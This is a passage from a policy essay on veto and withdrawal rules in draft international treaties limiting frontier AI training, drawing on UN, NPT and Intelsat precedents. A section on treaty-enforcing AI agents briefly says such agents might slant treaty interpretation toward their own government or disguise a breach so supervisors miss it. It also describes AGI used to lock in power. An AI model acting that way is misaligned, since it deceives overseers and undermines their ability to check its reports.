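Scher and colleagues' remaining argument is that control over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", because the United States and China lead in AI and no agreement can work without them. That is hard to dispute, and any realistic frontier AI treaty will probably need both governments' consent to major changes. But the argument shows only that their consent is necessary, not that it should be enough. The great powers at San Francisco made the same argument with at least as much force, and they still accepted that amending the Charter would also need the consent of two thirds of the membership.

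The same report estimates that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when developers elsewhere reached the same level. The agreement therefore depends on the cooperation of governments that have no vote on it.

Scher and colleagues expect to obtain that cooperation by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where the offers fail. They think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the two powers could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. This resembles Gruber's account of how weaker states join arrangements they dislike. The great powers at San Francisco could threaten only that there would be no organisation, whereas under the November draft the two powers can proceed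 without the other states and also leave those that stay out worse off.

### The price of leaving

A party that cannot vote on an amendment may still be able to leave. The test ban treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both allow withdrawal on three months' notice. A state that withdraws keeps its reactors, laboratories and missiles, and the treaty no longer restricts how it uses them.

The November draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over or disable the AI chips the agreement covers. Those chips would be easy to find, since the agreement depends on locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use.

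The rule would affect much more than research laboratories. The September draft defines a covered cluster as any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. It puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a country with 50,000 of them would give up about $1.6 billion in hardware, not counting the buildings and power lines it had built for them. The same kind of chip both trains new AI models and runs finished ones, so a country that left might have to switch off systems that its hospitals, banks and offices used every day.

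There is a good reason to make withdrawal difficult. If a state could gather chips and expertise inside the agreement and leave with them after three months, it could safely use membership to prepare for a race. The notes to MIRI's September draft mention North Korea, which belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it built nuclear weapons. Stricter withdrawal rules would have been useful in that case, and a frontier AI treaty would need similar ones.

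But a heavy penalty for leaving changes the value of the founders' control over amendments. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, a country values membership under the present text at 10, and being outside the agreement at 7 if it keeps its chips and at 2 if it loses them.

| Exit rule | Value of leaving | Largest loss the country will accept before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with its chips | 7 | 3 |
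| Surrenders or disables its chips | 2 | 8 |

With the easier exit, the country leaves if an amendment makes it worse off by 4, so founders who want to keep it must take that into account. With the harder exit, it stays and bears the loss. The founders can then impose a loss more than twice as large, although their formal powers are the same.

The same thing happens when a founder blocks a change that others want. In 1995, non-nuclear states had some influence over the nuclear powers because they could refuse to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently. Members of the November agreement that wanted a stricter limit or a seat on the Council would have little to withhold from the founders. They could threaten to resign together, but all of them would have to give up their chips first, and the two founders would know that this was unlikely.

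Older treaties that impose amendments on unwilling members, such as the IAEA Statute and the test ban treaty, often let those members withdraw on tolerable terms. MIRI's November draft removes the other parties' vote on amendments and also makes it hard for them to withdraw. Either provision can be defended on its own, but together they leave the other parties in a much weaker position than they would have under any of the treaties MIRI cites as models.

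The exit rule formally applies to the founders too, and if the United States left, it would have to surrender or disable more chips than any other country. It is hard to imagine who would force it to comply. China would be the only member left on the Council, and the rest of the coalition has never had the means to take equipment from a nuclear power. But the United States and China, the coalition's two strongest members, could together enforce the rule against a country like Chile or Kenya.

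A government that foresaw this might refuse to join until it had a vote, since its bargaining position would be strongest before it signed. But under the September draft, states outside the treaty may not own or operate without supervision AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and members must assist or at least not obstruct measures against dangerous development there. The November draft adds export controls, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project. A country with no AI industry might therefore sign anyway to keep its access to chips and services, while one that makes something essential to the coalition, as the Netherlands does, could hold out for a seat.

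## What a founders' veto would do in a frontier AI treaty

When Britain and the United States refused to extend the test ban in 1991, the existing rule kept the same effect. But a fixed limit on the computing operations used to train an AI model becomes looser over time, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. A founder that blocks a lower limit therefore allows more capable models each year, even though the treaty's text stays the same.

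### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both MIRI drafts. If training methods become g times more efficient each year, after t years a run at the limit achieves what would have taken g^t times as many operations at the start. The 1963 amendment to the UN Charter took 623 days (1.71 years) from the vote to entry into force, and the IMF reform of 2010 took 5.1 years. The table gives the factor by which the limit would loosen over those periods and over thirty days.

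| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | After 30 days | After 623 days | After 5.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.03 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 6.5 | about 280 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 21 | about 9,600 |

The threefold rate is a historical average that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Progress has been uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The sixfold rate is an assumption, set at twice the average. A single advance as large as the transformer would exceed a year's progress at that rate.

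Nobody knows how long the past rate of improvement will hold. Easy improvements may run out, and a method that helps one kind of model may do little for another. But AI systems that do AI research could greatly speed up progress. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which efficiency might improve by five orders of magnitude within a year, which is too fast for any amendment procedure that states have ever used.

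Even at the threefold rate, gains in efficiency would soon weaken the treaty's limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid training either. After a 6.5-fold gain in efficiency, a developer could legally train equally capable models.

The same drift affects the chips people may own without supervision. The November 2025 draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at full speed, these would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, which is too slow to attract many cheaters. With methods 6.5 times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 16 weeks. To give the same assurance, the limit would have to fall to a third of its size each year, reaching a single chip after about two and a half years.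 Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they do not want anyone to have to monitor those.

This is one of their reasons for also banning research into more efficient training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and investigators would watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. A ban that worked reasonably well might cut the yearly efficiency gain to about 1.5-fold, the figure in the table's top row. The limit would then loosen twofold, instead of 6.5-fold, during an amendment that took as long as the Charter's. But the definition of banned research would need updating too, and a founder could block that as easily as it could block a lower limit.

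### When one founder refuses an emergency cut

A technical change procedure is supposed to let a treaty's limits change quickly. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that saves as much computing as the transformer did. The Director-General of the treaty's technical body immediately cuts the limit from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to cancel the gain. Under the November draft, the cut lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

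On day 30 one of the two governments approves and the other refuses. The limit returns to 10^24 on day 31, and developers everywhere can use the new method for runs worth 7.2 times as much as before. The refusing government needs no allies and doesn't have to propose anything. It may not have to wait either, because a separate clause gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear from the draft how the two clauses fit together. It is also unclear from the thirty-day clause whether the Director-General could impose the same cut again on day 31.

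Neither government on Scher and colleagues' two-member Council could raise the limit alone. But while methods keep improving, either can weaken the treaty in much the same way by refusing to lower the limit.

The veto would work quite differently if the treaty had another rule for what happens when the founders disagree.

| Default if the founders disagree | Effect of one refusal | Which founder benefits |
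|---|---|---|
| The old limit returns after 30 days | The new method becomes legal at full scale | The one that wants to train |
| The cut stays until both agree to lift it | The stricter limit remains | The one that fears the new method |
| The limit falls each year unless both agree to stop | The limit keeps falling | The one that wants a lasting halt |
| The whole limit expires unless both renew it | All training becomes legal | The one that wants to leave |

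The two governments have the same veto in every row. Negotiators who could not agree to remove it could still reverse its effect by rewriting the sentence about day 31.

The stricter defaults also have drawbacks. If an emergency cut stays in force until both founders lift it, the founder with the weaker AI industry can keep a mistaken cut in place to hurt the stronger one. A scheduled fall in the limit requires assuming a value of g. If the schedule assumes 3 and the true rate is 6, the limit still loosens by a factor of about three in 623 days, while the reverse error tightens it by the same factor and forbids harmless work.

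A sensible compromise might keep an emergency cut in force for a year, long enough for both governments to test the new method, and then put any disagreement to a wider vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles objections to technical changes in roughly this way, and it worked for the nerve agents added in 2019. But a founder that accepted a wider vote would lose its veto over the treaty's most important number.

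### What naming the founders would lock in

Under the November draft, anyone training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. The developer would also have to give the technical body access to its code and data and, on request, copies of the model. The technical body would share information about the run with both governments. A Brazilian hospital group training a diagnostic model would have to meet these requirements, while Brazil would have no say over an American company's run. The technical body could exempt medical projects, but either founder could veto the exemption.

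The United States and China have good reason to inspect each other, because neither would trust the other's word. That distrust may also justify American and Chinese inspectors in third countries, where either power could hide a project, but it does not justify permanently excluding every other state from the role. Because Article IV of the draft names the two countries, India or the European Union could appoint an inspector with the same powers only if the United States and China both approved an amendment.

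The agreement would also preserve part of the founders' technical lead. A company that had trained a model above the limit before the agreement could keep using it and refine it with up to 10^23 FLOP, while a newcomer could not train an equivalent model. The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar effect. The comparison is slightly unfair because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, while no nuclear power has published a warhead design. Still, the companies with the most capable models mostly keep them private.

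Other states could catch up anyway. At the threefold rate, a legal training run after 5.1 years would achieve what once took about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Several countries might then have models as good as the founders' best at the signing, along with comparable companies, regulators and security concerns. A definition based on capability would then give these countries a vote, but a list of names would not.

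### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Founders' vetoes have depended on people who could change their minds or overlook a problem. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests, Congress closed the Nevada site against the president's wishes, and the 1963 amendment to the UN Charter took effect although governments disagreed about who had ratified it for China. AI might leave people less room to make such choices.

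Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, could let an institution keep its goals indefinitely. In the version of the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a dominant power trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, and makes its military and police systems obey that AGI. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to have it check that later versions still have the same goal. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

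Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, even if neither dominated the world. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty, which would require far better methods of reading a model's goals from its internal numbers. A government can also make its power permanent in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty.

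Forethought presents this as a possibility worth preparing for, not a confident forecast. The argument also runs into a tension when applied to a treaty like MIRI's. MIRI wants to halt development because nobody can reliably give an advanced AI the goals they choose, but an AI that enforced a treaty for centuries would need to have been given its goals reliably. A working ban on large training runs would also make such an AI hard to build.

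The danger would come when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problem of AI goals. The United States and China would decide together when to do so. They would then have the means to make an institution permanent and a treaty that already gave them control. AI systems could end up permanently enforcing a veto that negotiators had accepted as an emergency measure.

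*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, makes the more modest proposal that states deploy AI agents that obey their instructions except where that would breach a chosen treaty. An agent ordered to set up a training run would look for relevant clauses, interpret them, estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if it was too high. Each government could then show the others that its agents would comply with the treaty, with fewer intrusive inspections. The paper suggests that states leading in AI could make "nearly irrevocable" promises to share the benefits.

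A treaty promise that AI agents would carry out would be valuable to a country without a vote, but it would be only as firm as the amendment clause, because the agents would follow the treaty's text, including its procedure for changing that text. Under the November draft, the United States and China could delete a promise to share benefits in an afternoon, and every agent would accept the new version the next morning. If the beneficiaries could veto such a change, the agents would make the promise about as strong as a promise between states can be.

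Agents would also need definite answers to questions that diplomats can leave open, such as who could ratify for China in 1965. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether an emergency cut had lapsed, American and Chinese agents might apply different limits on the same day, each with a plausible legal argument.

The paper raises doubts about whether agents could interpret a treaty fairly. AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition for students received average to superior scores in 2025, but judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for establishing a rule of customary law even when they had not used it to reach their answers. Training also tends to reward answers that please the user, so an agent might stretch a clause in its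 own government's favour. A more capable agent might justify a breach so skilfully that its supervisors would miss the flaw.

If the rule covered only some of a state's agents, an official could also evade it by giving a forbidden task to another department's agents. Each party would have to check that the other's agents were still running with the agreed text. The paper concludes that today's agents are too brittle for direct use in this role, which seems right for a treaty whose violation could be catastrophic. They might be useful sooner for warning human officials that an order may breach the treaty.

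### Narrower vetoes

Negotiators could give the leading states less than a veto over everything.

| Design | What a founder keeps | What other parties gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain veto | Power to block any change | Nothing | Fixed limits loosen while founders disagree |
| Veto over loosening only | Power to block a higher limit | A majority can lower the limit | Founders face cuts they oppose |
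| Veto for a share of computing | A veto while its share lasts | A chance to earn a veto | Rewards buying chips |
| Veto that expires | A full veto for some years | A new bargain later | The founder may no longer need the treaty |
| Separate majorities | A vote among founders | A collective veto | Little help to them if there are only two founders |

If founders could veto only a loosening of the limit, a majority could keep an emergency cut in force on day 31 over one founder's objection. But states without an AI industry, which would lose little from a cut, could also form a majority and lower the limit to almost nothing. Drafters could reduce that risk by letting the majority lower the limit only as fast as measured efficiency improves. The founders would then be accepting a constant effective limit rather than giving the majority unlimited power over their companies.

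Founders would sometimes find it hard to tell whether a change loosens the limit. The November draft counts the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If two 8-bit operations are worth one 16-bit operation and a committee decided to count only the equivalent, a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could run twice as many operations under the same limit. A veto over loosening would therefore have to cover definitions and counting rules too.

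If vetoes depended on each state's share of the world's monitored AI computing, they would change hands as power shifted. A threshold of 10 per cent would allow at most ten veto holders, and a threshold of 15 per cent at most six. If each holder had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, all ten would accept it 11 per cent of the time, and all six 26 per cent of the time. The treaty's inspectors would already be counting chips, so they would have the data to calculate each state's share.

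However, a country with 9 per cent would have a strong reason to buy more chips, which would undermine a treaty meant to stop a race. The Antarctic Treaty's research requirement similarly encouraged applicants to build stations. The parties would also have to decide whether a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American company counts for Malaysia or the United States. Counting by location would let small countries gain a vote by hosting foreign companies' data centres, and they might then vote as those companies' governments wished.

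Separate majorities would require an amendment to win a majority of the founders and a majority of the other parties. If the United States and China were the only founders, each could still block an amendment alone, because a majority of two is both of them. The other parties would gain a collective veto, which they could use to stop the two founders from loosening the limit together. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, six would be enough. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, at least six would agree 91 per cent of the time, and all nine only 13 per cent. Amendments would be easier to pass, but the two most powerful founders would have to accept that the other seven could outvote them.

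### An expiring privilege: Intelsat

The United States accepted control of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, on the condition that it would renegotiate the terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells Intelsat's history and treats it as a model for governing AI.

In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. But it was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted to reach developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve, and to prevent AT&T from gaining a private monopoly. In August 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT, a company Congress had created, managed the system.

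Votes depended on expected use, which the parties estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, and calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and no decision could pass without its support. New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and Forethought gives 50.5 per cent as the guaranteed American minimum. (A 17 per cent cut would reduce 60.1 to 49.9, so one of these figures must be slightly wrong.)

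The United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond its own, and since Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent together, at least one European state had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. A treaty on AI could similarly send a disputed emergency cut to a different vote.

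The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control for the time being and secured an obligation to negotiate permanent terms, with every party having a say. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as they could.

Talks on the permanent terms began in February 1969 and took three conferences. A compromise proposal from Japan and Australia formed the basis of the final text, which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. It also required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979 and gave states a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block any decision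 that needed more than 60 per cent, but it lost its guaranteed majority after eight and a half years.

The Intelsat promise worked better than the one at San Francisco because the founders had a duty to convene negotiations and produce a new agreement. The United States also had less reason to defend its votes once it had obtained what it most wanted from its early control, a system of geostationary satellites that could serve developing countries with simple ground stations.

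Forethought applies this to AI in a 2026 note. It labels the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The proposal differs from MIRI's in purpose, because members would build AGI together and forbid anyone else to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member. Definitive terms would replace the interim ones within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

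The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. An amendment would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block one alone, and the nine founders together could just pass one with their 67 per cent. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If only voting shares counted towards the total and companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is more than two thirds, and could amend the treaty by itself. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves that condition out.

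The timing is a more serious weakness. Intelsat's bargain expired while the American lead was shrinking, but a state that controlled the first AGI might see its lead grow. Forethought acknowledges in its history of Intelsat that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Five years after AGI, the other members could have a legal right to better terms but no way to insist on them. The draft treaty sets a date for new terms but doesn't provide for the members missing it, so a founder that liked the old terms could let the talks fail.

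The proposal includes physical safeguards against this. Each founder's leader would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless six of the nine agreed. These measures might restrain the United States better than a vote would, provided nobody found a way around them.

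In a treaty that limits training, it would be simpler for the founders' vetoes to expire ten years after signing unless two thirds of the other parties voted to renew them. The founders would then need the other parties' support to keep their vetoes, and the expiry date would not depend on a committee's judgement about whether AGI had arrived.

### The case for a plain veto

The strongest argument for giving the United States and China a full and permanent veto is that they may not join without one. Scher and colleagues observe that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. A vote by a hundred other governments would not reassure them of that.

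The two governments have a fairer claim to a veto than the founders of some earlier treaties had. Dahomey's objection to the nuclear veto would have less force here, because a limit on frontier training would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, at least at first. A majority that voted to tighten the limit would be imposing a burden that few of its members shared. If either founder then refused to comply, nobody could enforce the new limit, and the treaty might collapse in a dispute over a rule that had never worked.

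The argument depends on how much a veto would improve the chances of an agreement. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40 per cent chance of both governments joining if they have plain vetoes and a 10 per cent chance if they have none. The treaty with vetoes is then the better choice if it would be worth more than a quarter as much as the treaty without them. Even a treaty whose limit loosened for years at a time might be worth that much.

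But suppose there were a 35 per cent chance that they would join if their vetoes expired after ten years. The plain version would then have to be worth at least seven eighths as much as the expiring one. That would be hard to achieve if other states reached the frontier in the meantime, or if AI systems could make the founders' control permanent. A plain veto may well be better than no veto but worse than a limited one.

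Nobody can know these chances before governments negotiate, and a government that would settle for less has an incentive to deny it. The smaller states at San Francisco and the Europeans in Intelsat both won their concessions before they signed. If drafters offer Washington and Beijing permanent vetoes before either has asked for one, they give up the opportunity to bargain.
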